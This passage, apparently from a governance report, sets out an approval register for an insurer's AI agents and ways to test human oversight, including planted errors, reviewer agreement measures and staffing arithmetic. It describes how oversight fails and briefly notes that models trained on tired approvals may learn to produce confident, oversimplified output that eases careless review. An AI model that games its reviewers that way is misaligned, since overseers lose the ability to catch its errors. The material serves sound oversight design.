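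To build the register, the insurer can take its list of everything each system can reach and ask who holds each of the seven powers over each item. The answers should describe what happens now, even if that is embarrassing. The insurer can also ask three people separately who would stop the claims agent if it had to be stopped tonight. If they give three different names, it is unclear who holds that power, and the insurer has a gap to fix.

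The chief executive should approve the finished register and any later change to who holds a power. Otherwise, a manager could increase her own authority by editing the register. The system should not take any action that is not in the register until somebody adds it, which follows IMDA's advice to refuse actions that no approval policy covers.

### The insurer's register

The entries below are illustrative. The heads of risk, compliance and IT security appear in several rows because they don't run any of the four deployments and gain little from a quick launch.

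| Deployment and power | Role | Deputy | Limit | Evidence | Expiry | Who may not use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: launch | Head of customer service | Service manager | 5% of visitors for a fortnight, then all | Test answers, handover rehearsal, working off switch | 12 months | The team that built it |
| Chat: widen permissions | Head of compliance, with the product manager | Compliance manager | One new topic at a time | Attempts to lead the service off its topics | 12 months | The product manager alone |
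| Chat: approve an action | Nobody for single replies; the policy wording's owner for source documents | Second wording specialist | Her own policies | Version, expiry date, changes | The document's expiry date | Whoever drafted the document |
| Chat: override | Employee who takes the handover | Named manager, also for larger sums | Losses up to €500 | Transcript and current wording | That case | A friend or relative of the customer |
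| Chat: suspend | Any reviewer for a topic; duty manager for the whole service | Next person on the rota | No minimum | One bad answer | Until restart | Nobody |
| Chat: restart | Head of customer service | Service manager | Whatever somebody suspended | Corrected source, full set of test questions | Review after a week | Whoever made the correction |
| Chat: exception | Head of compliance | Compliance manager | One topic | Written reason | 7 days | Whoever asked |
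| Code: launch | Head of engineering | Head of claims systems | 20 engineers, internal reporting tools | Failed attempts to reach the live database | 2 months | The pilot team's manager |
| Code: widen permissions | Head of IT security | Security manager | No standing production passwords | The same test with the new tool connected | 6 months | Engineers who want the tool |
| Code: approve an action | Expert reviewer for a risky change; head of claims systems for a release | Second expert; release manager | Cover rules also need the wording's owner | Changed lines, test results, plan for going back | Any further edit | Whoever asked for the change |
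| Code: override | Engineer on duty | Second engineer on the rota | Restoring the last approved version | A fault in the live system | Review next morning | Nobody |
| Code: suspend | Any engineer for her own sessions; engineer on duty for everyone | Second engineer on the rota | No minimum | Suspicion | Until restart | Nobody |
| Code: restart | Head of engineering | Head of claims systems | The earlier permissions | Cause found, database test repeated | Review after a week | The engineer whose session failed |
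| Code: exception | Second engineer | Head of claims systems | One exact command | The command and its expected effect | Once the command has run | The engineer who asked |
| Claims: launch | Director of claims | Deputy director | Water and storm claims under €500; €40,000 an hour, €200,000 a day | Head of risk's rating, tests of what the agent does after a refusal | 3 months | The vendor's staff |
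| Claims: widen permissions | Director of claims and head of risk together | Deputy director; risk manager | Home claims within the director's €50,000 | Measured error and detection rates | End of the current grant | One person signing twice |
| Claims: approve an action | Claims handler | A handler with the same authority, after two hours | €500 or more, and every refusal | Sum, account and clause from company records | That payment only | Anyone who knows the claimant |
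| Claims: override | Claims handler | A handler with the same authority | Claims within her own authority | Policy, invoice, photographs | That claim | Anyone who knows the claimant |
| Claims: suspend | Any handler | Night duty manager | The whole agent | Suspicion | Until restart | Nobody |
| Claims: restart | Director of claims and head of risk together | Deputy director; risk manager | The earlier limits or lower | Cause found, failed claims run again | Review next day | Whoever made the repair |
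| Claims: exception | Director of claims | Deputy director | A higher daily cap | About 20 of that morning's payments | Midnight | Handlers |
| Adviser: launch | Head of underwriting | Senior underwriter | Home insurance | Prices compared across groups of applicants | 12 months | Sales managers |
| Adviser: widen permissions | Head of underwriting and head of compliance together | Senior underwriter; compliance manager | No life or health pricing without a new legal assessment | Legal classification, accuracy on the new kind of file | 12 months | Sales managers |
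| Adviser: approve an action | Underwriter | Another underwriter | Her own pricing authority | The application; the full file before declining | The quotation's expiry date | Anyone who earns commission on the sale |
| Adviser: override | Underwriter | Another underwriter | Any price within her authority | One sentence of reasons | That file | A manager who hasn't read the file |
| Adviser: suspend | Any underwriter for a kind of house; senior underwriter for the whole system | Head of underwriting | No minimum | A repeated error | Until restart | Nobody |
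| Adviser: restart | Head of underwriting | Senior underwriter | Whatever somebody suspended | Prices that underwriters set without seeing the adviser's | Review after a month | Whoever corrected the adviser |
| Adviser: exception | Senior underwriter | Head of underwriting | One price beyond the hard limit on premium changes | The full file | That quotation | The underwriter who asked |

### Where the entries differ most

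The entries for approving an action differ widely. For the chat service, the owner of the policy wording approves documents instead of replies, so her mistakes can affect thousands of people, whereas a handler's mistake usually affects one claim. An underwriter approves every price, so the register has to specify what she reads.

Stopping the claims agent requires much less authority than restarting it. If a handler suspects a fault and has to wait two hours for the director, the agent could pay out another €80,000 before it stops, even with the hourly cap. An unnecessary two-hour stop would delay about 83 claims, assuming claims arrive evenly day and night. This would inconvenience customers, but the insurer could still pay them later the same day. The handler also needs to know that nobody will discipline her for an honest false alarm.

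The head of risk must also sign for the agent to restart because several hundred customers may be waiting by then, and the director, unlike the head of risk, has a queue to clear and will want the agent back. The chat service can restart on one signature because its head can leave the doubtful topic switched off and let the service answer everything else.

Widening the claims agent's permissions also requires approval from two people. A higher threshold immediately saves handlers' time, and so money in the director's own budget, but the extra wrong payments may take months to appear.

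The expiry dates range from midnight to a year. An exception should expire sooner than an ordinary permission, or it will become the new rule. After a storm, for example, nobody has a pressing reason to lower the cap again, so the payment software should lower it overnight.

### How PwC Singapore divides the work

PwC Singapore has published a simpler division for the agents that draft its internal reports. According to IMDA, it assigns responsibility to four groups:

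| Group | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms that the business needs the application and that it suits the purpose; answers for its responsible use and for human oversight |
| Technology Risk Management Team | Helps assess risks and advises on controls for tools, models, access rights and data sources |
| AI Factory, the technical team | Designs, builds and monitors the application, and manages updates |
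| Users and subject specialists | Check, correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it |

The best feature is that the technical team watches for changes in the underlying model and puts updates through the firm's normal change process. Someone using the application to draft a report can't be expected to notice that the model has changed. The risk team is also separate from the builders.

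But PwC's four groups don't match the seven powers neatly. The risk team advises on access rights, but it's unclear whether it can refuse them. IMDA's account also doesn't identify who may suspend or restart the application. These gaps matter little for a drafting tool, since a bad draft has no effect until somebody uses it. A company that used the same four groups for an agent that pays claims would have to assign those powers.

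### What the FCA found in British firms

In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They draw on its supervision of firms, its talks with industry and its programmes that help firms test AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements. The FCA describes the examples as illustrative, so they are good evidence that the poor practices happen but can't show how common they are.

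Some firms launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks appeared, staff had no clear route for raising a problem or challenging a decision, and that adding the rules afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch.

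The FCA is sceptical of human review as a general remedy. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the regulator's warning that manual review can turn into box-ticking, or give firms false comfort while the underlying fault remains. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that if people keep having to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. If a handler at the insurer corrects the same slow-leak payment every morning, the insurer has a reason to fix the policy summary.

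The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own parts of the business and to own its risks from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what they are told. Compliance, risk and internal audit need both the expertise and the authority to intervene. According to Mondaq, the FCA will probably ask who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. The insurer could answer both questions from its register.

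Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents. An inventory can reveal an agent that somebody set up and forgot, but it doesn't show who may stop that agent. The insurer therefore needs both the inventory and the register. Each agent should have one inventory entry that links to the register, and an agent without that link shouldn't have a working password.

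Many firms will need such a list. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The result may not hold for the whole sector.

In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for companies that develop or deploy agents in financial services. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should prepare for customers who send their own agents, and work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Most registers would need a new entry to cover this. For example, if a customer's agent asks the insurer to pay her claim into a digital wallet that the agent controls, someone must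 already have decided whether to allow it. The insurer could treat this as widening the claims agent's permissions, which would require the director and the head of risk to agree.

### What a contract can divide, and what it can't transfer

An outside vendor runs the insurer's claims agent, so some entries in the register depend on another company's staff. The contract has to make those entries work. IMDA suggests that it cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and that the deployer ask for a separate identity for each agent, narrowly limited keys, and logs of the tools the agent used. For the claims agent, the insurer might also require the vendor to:

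- give 30 days' notice of a new model, with a copy to test
- stop the agent within 15 minutes of a call, at any hour
- report any fault it finds at another customer that could affect the insurer
- help trace the affected claims after an error

If the vendor refuses, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether it can accept the risk. The deployer could choose another product, build its own, or give the agent less access. The insurer might let an agent without proper logs draft payments but not make them.

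Insurers still need to test what vendors promise in contracts. National Law Review reports that the FCA found firms that had relied on vendors' assurances without checking them, and one firm that had to redesign its product after the model behind it was retired. Notice of a change is useful only if someone at the insurer has time to run the tests on the new model before it replaces the old one, so the register should name that person too.

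An insurer that buys an AI system from a vendor is still responsible for complying with the law. The Paypers reports that the FCA holds British firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought it. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm that buys technology remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. Under the AI Act, a vendor could help train the people who oversee a high-risk system, but the insurer would still have to assign them.

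A contract between two companies cannot take away the rights of a customer who never signed it. If the claims agent wrongly refuses to pay for her flooded kitchen, she can claim from the insurer under her policy. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the vendor, but whether it succeeds depends on the contract and the vendor's ability to pay. Suppose the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees, which are €120,000. If a faulty agent pays out its full daily cap of €200,000 on false claims and the claimants return none of it, the insurer loses at least €80,000.

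Some judgements don't belong in the contract. The vendor's engineers may know why the agent paid a claim for a slow leak, but they have no authority to decide what the insurer's policies cover, and they shouldn't be able to do so by changing the agent's instructions.

### How a register fails

Suppose the insurer gives the power to suspend the agent to its "AI governance committee", which has eight members and meets every four weeks. If the slow-leak error starts the day after a meeting, the agent will have made about 560 wrong payments by the next one. The committee can't be reached at night, and each member may assume that another has read the papers. A committee is useful for criticising a proposed launch, as the ethics panel in the FCA's example did, and it could have the power to block one. A single named person should still approve the launch and answer for the result.

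Naming a person doesn't help if she can't act, and the director of claims still depends on the vendor's engineers to switch off her agent. The insurer can solve this itself by giving her and every handler a button that blocks the agent's account in its payment software. The agent may keep running, but it can't pay anyone. The insurer should test the button unannounced, preferably on a weekend, and time how long payments take to stop.

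People can approve their own requests even when a rule forbids it. For example, a deputy director might ask for a higher daily cap on Friday, and the director might go on leave before answering. On Monday the deputy holds the director's powers, and if the software checks only for the right role, he can approve his own request. The software should also check whether the requester and approver are the same person, and if they are, send the request to the head of risk. Two colleagues can also get around the rule by approving everything the other submits. Assigning reviewers at random makes this harder, though a small team may need someone from another department to do some of the reviews.

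The last failure is a mismatch between the register and the payment software, which an auditor who reads only the register will miss. Suppose an engineer raises the agent's limit in the software to €5,000 for a test and forgets to change it back, while the register still lists €500. Most of the 200 larger claims a day can now be paid without a handler's approval. The daily cap would eventually stop the agent, but the director might attribute the extra payments to bad weather and raise the cap.

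Where possible, the software should take its limits directly from the register. Otherwise, it should compare its limits with the register every night and report any difference to the head of risk. A tester can also try to make a payment of €501 from the agent's account, which should fail. Software can't enforce every entry, however. It can record that an underwriter had a file open for six minutes, but not whether she read it. The register should mark such entries so that nobody mistakes them for hard limits.

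### Who should take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can take the blame for it despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

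One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' mistakes put the aircraft into a stall from which they didn't recover. Public accounts focused on those mistakes. Elish argues that the mistakes were also a product of the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a crisis.

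A claims handler could easily end up in the same position. At six minutes each, she can review 80 payments in an eight-hour shift. If the director assigns her 240, she has two minutes for each. When she approves a false claim, the log will show her name, the time and the word "approved", but probably not who set her workload.

There are serious reasons to hold the final approver responsible anyway. She was the last person who could have prevented the harm, and she has less reason to read the next file if a careless approval has no consequences. Spreading responsibility among designers, managers and vendors may also leave nobody accountable. Hsu (2024), then the acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, warned that AI greatly diffuses accountability. GRIP's *Shared responsibility key to developing the trust we need in AI* reports his view that AI made it "easier to disclaim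 responsibility for bad outcomes" than any other recent technology.

Other professions do hold one person responsible, but they also give that person the authority the responsibility requires. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. In an emergency, she may depart from other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. A handler who needs her manager's permission to refuse a €640 payment has far less authority than that.

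Sometimes both the operator and the company are at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to guard against complacency. Prosecutors saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She chose to look at her phone, and I doubt that the effect of automation on attention should excuse that entirely, but a company that pays people to watch a machine that rarely fails should expect their attention to drift.

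The approver's responsibility should therefore depend on what she could have known and done. If a handler has six minutes, the whole file and an easy way to refuse, and still approves a €6,400 payment on a €640 invoice, she should be held responsible. If she had only two minutes and a screen showing just a name and a sum, most of the responsibility belongs to the director who set up the work that way. The insurer owes the customer the same compensation in either case, so the customer doesn't have to wait while the company works out who was responsible.

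In Britain, the FCA already places some of the responsibility on senior managers, whom it expects to take reasonable steps to manage AI risks in their areas. In TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a lawyer who advises insurers takes the view that boards and senior managers remain personally accountable for customer outcomes, whether a person or a machine produced them. That could create a crumple zone at senior level if a manager is held accountable for an agent she can't stop. The insurer can reduce the danger at both levels by recording each handler's daily number of reviews in the register, next to the name of the manager who approved that number.

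## Checking that approvers can judge what they approve

The approval register can show that a claims handler reviewed 240 payments on Tuesday and that the director of claims set that number, but not whether the handler would have recognised a bad payment. To find out, the insurer has to examine the conditions she works under and then test which bad payments she catches.

### What an approver needs

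A real approval requires information, expertise, time, the power to refuse and a reason to care. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar at which computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers worked from much the same conditions as Sterz and colleagues had proposed. One talk argued that anyone with enough power and knowledge to oversee a system well is also morally responsible for what happens. If so, an insurer whose handlers can't fairly be blamed for a false claim should doubt that those handlers can oversee the system well.

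The insurer can check most of these conditions separately. To test the information, it can show a senior handler ten old claims, including some known to be false, on the ordinary approval screen. If she can't pick out the false ones either, the problem is the screen, and training the other handlers won't help. To test expertise and the power to refuse, the insurer can adapt the underwriters' test for claims handlers. To test whether handlers have enough time, it can measure how long an unhurried expert takes and compare that with the quota. An expert with 20 seconds may do no better than a novice with an hour, because strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another.

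It is harder to test whether approvers have a reason to care. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer on which the system tended to give too many points, or making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. Some preferred the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find mistakes. These are the participants' impressions, so they don't show which approach caught the most wrong grades.

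The participants also wanted to know exactly what their job was, contribute something that mattered and talk to other reviewers. The insurer can provide some of this with little effort. Somebody should tell each handler every week what happened to the payments she refused, because a handler who never finds out has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

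Mitchell and colleagues argue that an approver who meets all these conditions on her first day may no longer meet them a year later, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. People who rely on a machine get less practice but still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did.

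They argue that the user of an AI agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. She falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the knowledge she would need to notice when such an explanation is wrong.

When training AI systems, developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system did well. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the next version may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder.

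The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of the evidence it cites supports its claim more directly than the rest. One study recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found weaker connectivity among those who used a language model. But writing an essay isn't supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't prove a lasting loss. Software developers have complained that reviewing agents' work is stultifying, which is believable but doesn't show how many errors they miss. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors.

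### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. Once they had it, the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

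The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in procedures without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, something other than the software may explain it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the statistical adjustment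 missed. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed.

The best evidence on the other side is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

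| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

This result doesn't refute the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured them after they no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose a skill. Some trainees did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and two years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence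 interval includes a fall of roughly 5 percentage points.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal. Both studies also measured how well doctors work without AI. An approver needs a related but different skill, noticing when the AI is wrong, which neither study tested.

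### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent prompts her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust their habits. The difference is real, but they assume that people can't learn to supervise plans. Nobody has shown this, and the trainees in Norway at least didn't get worse.

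The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no screen relieves the fatigue of a long shift. The experiments on doctors who received wrong advice support their point that explanations can be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect better-trained models to make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that laws require oversight now and that people's approval is a poor training signal if they approve carelessly. The insurer's slow-leak error also shows a limit of better training, because it came from an outdated document and even a perfectly obedient model would have repeated it.

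Using the adviser could plausibly erode the underwriters' skill, but this is unproven. The insurer can check cheaply by testing how well they price houses without the adviser, once before they start using it and every six months afterwards. Without the first test, it would have no baseline for telling whether they got worse.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Careful reviewers of an accurate system would rarely object either, so two rejections in 400 recommendations a day don't prove that the underwriters are rubber-stamping. If nobody rejects a correct recommendation by mistake, then

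rejections = recommendations × error rate × detection rate

Two very different departments could both produce two rejections a day:

400 × 0.56% × 90% ≈ 2

400 × 5% × 10% = 2

In the first case, the adviser is rarely wrong and the underwriters catch nearly all its errors, so about one a week gets through. In the second, 18 get through every day. The override rate is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from that rate alone how often the adviser is wrong or what share of its errors the underwriters catch. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, since the underwriters may be rejecting good advice.

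Changes in the rejection rate are more informative than the rate itself. Suppose the software assigns files at random and underwriters reject 1% of them in the morning but 0.2% in the late afternoon. The adviser's recommendations are no better in the afternoon, so the underwriters are probably getting tired, as the testers who answered Anthropic's permission prompts seem to have done.

Response time has a similar problem. An experienced underwriter may need only 30 seconds for a standard modern flat, but it is more worrying if she spends the same time on a thatched farmhouse that has flooded twice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the work, and whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. The insurer could count how often underwriters open the surveyor's report on its most expensive houses. If underwriters know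 about the count, though, they can open the report without reading it.

### Giving two reviewers the same files

Disagreement between reviewers reveals errors that a single reviewer's figures hide. Suppose two underwriters separately review the same 400 recommendations. Each rejects eight, and four of the rejections are the same. They agree on 392 of the 400, or 98%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each rejected eight files at random would agree on about 96%, because nearly all the files are approvals. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

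κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. These two underwriters are about halfway.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. If all the rejections were right, the second underwriter caught four of the eight errors that the first one caught, so her detection rate is about 50%. Since she caught eight in all, there were probably about

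8 × 8 / 4 = 16

errors. Together they found 12, which leaves about four that neither noticed.

The estimate is too low if some errors are harder to see than others, because both reviewers will find the easy ones. It cannot account for errors from a source the reviewers share, such as the outdated summary.

### Errors planted on purpose

The most direct measure is to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such mistakes canaries and cite research on airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

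At the insurer, the head of risk's staff could alter 30 recommendations over a month, one or two a day. One might fail to account for an earlier flood, and another might misplace a decimal point. The quotation system must stop an altered price from reaching an applicant even if the underwriter approves it, and should show her the mistake soon afterwards. A rejection should count as catching the mistake only if she gives the right reason.

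Suppose the underwriters catch 18 of the 30, or 60%. With so few trials, the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is about 42% to 75%. The head of underwriting therefore knows that her staff miss a good many errors, but not whether they catch most of them. If they catch 22 of 30 the next month, the improvement could easily be luck. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take about 370 planted errors, or a year at 30 a month. Dividing the 30 among five people leaves six each, far too few to rank them.

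Even so, combining the 60% catch rate with the override rate gives an estimate of how many errors get through. If the underwriters correctly reject two real recommendations a day and catch 60% of errors, the adviser makes about 3.3 errors a day and 1.3 get through. The ends of the interval give a range of 0.7 to 2.8 getting through. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

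That assumption may not hold, because people can plant only the mistakes they think of. Staff who work from the outdated summary, for example, will never plant a slow-leak error. The best errors to plant are ones that customers or auditors found in the past. Planting too many will make reviewers more alert than usual, and the result will look better than their normal performance.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. The insurer should keep the results out of pay reviews. Otherwise, underwriters will learn to recognise planted errors and may warn each other about them.

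### Staffing 400 recommendations a day

About 20 underwriters now handle the adviser's recommendations alongside other work. Suppose the finance director asks whether one full-time reviewer could do it instead. If she spends six hours of her day reviewing, she has

6 × 3,600 / 400 = 54 seconds

for each recommendation. That is long enough to read the price and the adviser's reasons, but not to check either against the application. A check that includes the application, the flood history and the policy wording might take four minutes. For 400 files this comes to 26.7 hours, so the insurer would need five reviewers.

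Suppose that 2% of the recommendations, or eight a day, are wrong, which is worse than the planted errors suggested. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 40% of errors when spending 54 seconds on each recommendation and 90% when spending four minutes. One reviewer working at the faster pace would miss 4.8 errors a day, while five working at the slower pace would miss 0.8 in total. The insurer should replace these assumed detection rates with its own results from planted errors before it hires anyone.

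At €40 an hour for an eight-hour day, the four additional reviewers cost €1,280 a day and stop four more errors, or €320 per error. That is hard to justify on money alone if a typical error overcharges a customer by €60. If the error denies cover to someone who needs insurance to get a mortgage, €320 is a low price for preventing it. The average cost doesn't account for how serious each error is, so the insurer shouldn't give every file the same four minutes.

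The plan also needs spare reviewers. If each reviewer works 220 of the year's roughly 250 working days, keeping five at work requires employing six. When one of the five is ill and nobody replaces her, the other four have 3.6 minutes per file. The head of underwriting should decide beforehand which files will wait on such a day, because otherwise the reviewers will speed up.

### Where the 70 to 75% figure comes from

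The opinion piece in The Business Times puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs, a figure from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). McKinsey is a little more cautious, saying that model usage fees are "frequently" as low as 20 to 25% of those costs. The 70 to 75% figure leaves out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey says model costs are high for tasks like generating code, so oversight is presumably a smaller share there.

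The article's text doesn't describe a sample or method. McKinsey advises companies on this kind of project, and the figure is best read as a consultant's rule of thumb.

Other figures in the article suggest how oversight can make up most of the cost even when people review few cases. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In one example, doubling the number of new customers from 2,500 to 5,000 a year adds about $5,000, or $2 per additional customer. If oversight is 70 to 75% of that, it costs about $1.40 to $1.50 per customer, which would pay for a $7 to $15 review of every fifth to tenth customer. At $40 an hour, that is roughly 10 to 22 minutes of an expert's time. These figures may not come from the same agent, so the calculation shows only that such a large share for oversight is plausible.

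Cost per prevented error is a better guide to whether a company has too much oversight than oversight's share of total cost, which can rise even if nobody hires another reviewer. If the model costs €25 and oversight costs €75, oversight is 75% of the total. If the model's price then halves, that share rises to 86%. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and the remaining reviews are simpler, which makes sense if the insurer also counts the errors that get through afterwards.

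### Getting more from the same reviewers

If the insurer can afford only one reviewer, it can give her fewer files. In six hours she can spend four minutes on each of 90. Suppose the software picks the 90 riskiest, such as old houses and unusually large changes in price, and these contain five of the day's eight errors. She catches 4.5 of them, so 3.5 of the eight get through, compared with 4.8 when she skims all 400 files. To catch more than she would by skimming, she needs the 90 files to contain at least 3.6 of the errors, about twice as many as a random selection would. Nobody looks at the other 310 files, and one of them may belong to someone whom the adviser treats unfairly in a way no one expected, so she should spend some of her time on a random few.

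A second AI system could choose the files instead. Suppose it flags 70% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then has about 45 files and eight minutes for each. If she catches 90% of the errors among them, about three wrong recommendations still get through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such automated checks for properties that need no judgement, such as whether the address on the application matches the one on the quotation. They also mention a proposal for "guardian agents" that would watch for signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping.

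An automated checker makes the review less independent. If half of the eight errors come from the outdated summary and the checker also uses that summary, it flags none of those four, and 5.5 errors a day get through. The reviewer may also assume that anything unflagged is safe.

| Arrangement | Reviewers at work | Time per file | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, quickly | 1 | 54 seconds | 4.8 |
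| Every file, carefully | 5 | 4 minutes | 0.8 |
| The 90 riskiest files | 1 | 4 minutes | 3.5 |
| The 45 files an AI checker flags | 1 | 8 minutes | 3.0 |
| The same, if the checker shares the outdated summary | 1 | More than 8 minutes | 5.5 |

All the figures are illustrative. To get real figures, the insurer should plant errors among all 400 recommendations, including those the reviewer never sees. If a planted error isn't selected for her review, there is a fault in how recommendations are selected.

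Hard limits work without a reviewer's attention. If the quotation system rejects any recommendation that changes a premium by more than 15%, no reviewer has to catch a misplaced decimal point. But on a €600 premium, an error of up to €90 still passes. The limit also blocks correct prices for unusual houses, and somebody has to deal with those manually.

Rotation addresses fatigue and perhaps skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. If each reviewer spent one day in five pricing houses without the adviser, a careful check of every file would take six reviewers instead of five. The unassisted prices would partly make up for the extra staffing by showing whether each reviewer's skill is holding up. No study described here has tested whether rotation preserves the ability to catch an AI system's errors, though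 the Norwegian results give some hope that time away from the software is enough. Rotation also reduces familiarity with the work, since an underwriter who has just moved from motor to home insurance may not know which streets flood.

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine such measures, and they point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a reviewer doesn't notice that her judgement is failing. If the adviser's developers want to use the underwriters' approvals to improve the next version, the insurer should also limit them to files that a second person has checked without seeing the first decision. Otherwise the adviser may learn to repeat errors that tired underwriters missed.

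## Keeping records, changing permissions and handling incidents

Planted errors show the insurer how often its reviewers miss something, but they don't help when a customer asks about one decision. Suppose she disputes a refusal eight months later, after the handler has left, the vendor has replaced the model and somebody has corrected the policy summary. How much the insurer can find out then depends on what it recorded at the time.

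### What an outsider needs to reconstruct an approval

A log entry that reads "approved, 14:32, user 0417" proves only that somebody clicked. An auditor or a court needs to see the information the approver had when making the decision. If the claims agent proposes paying €640 and the handler reduces the sum to €460 because of the policy's excess, the record should include both amounts and the reason for the change.

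| Part of the record | For this payment | Why a shorter entry isn't enough |
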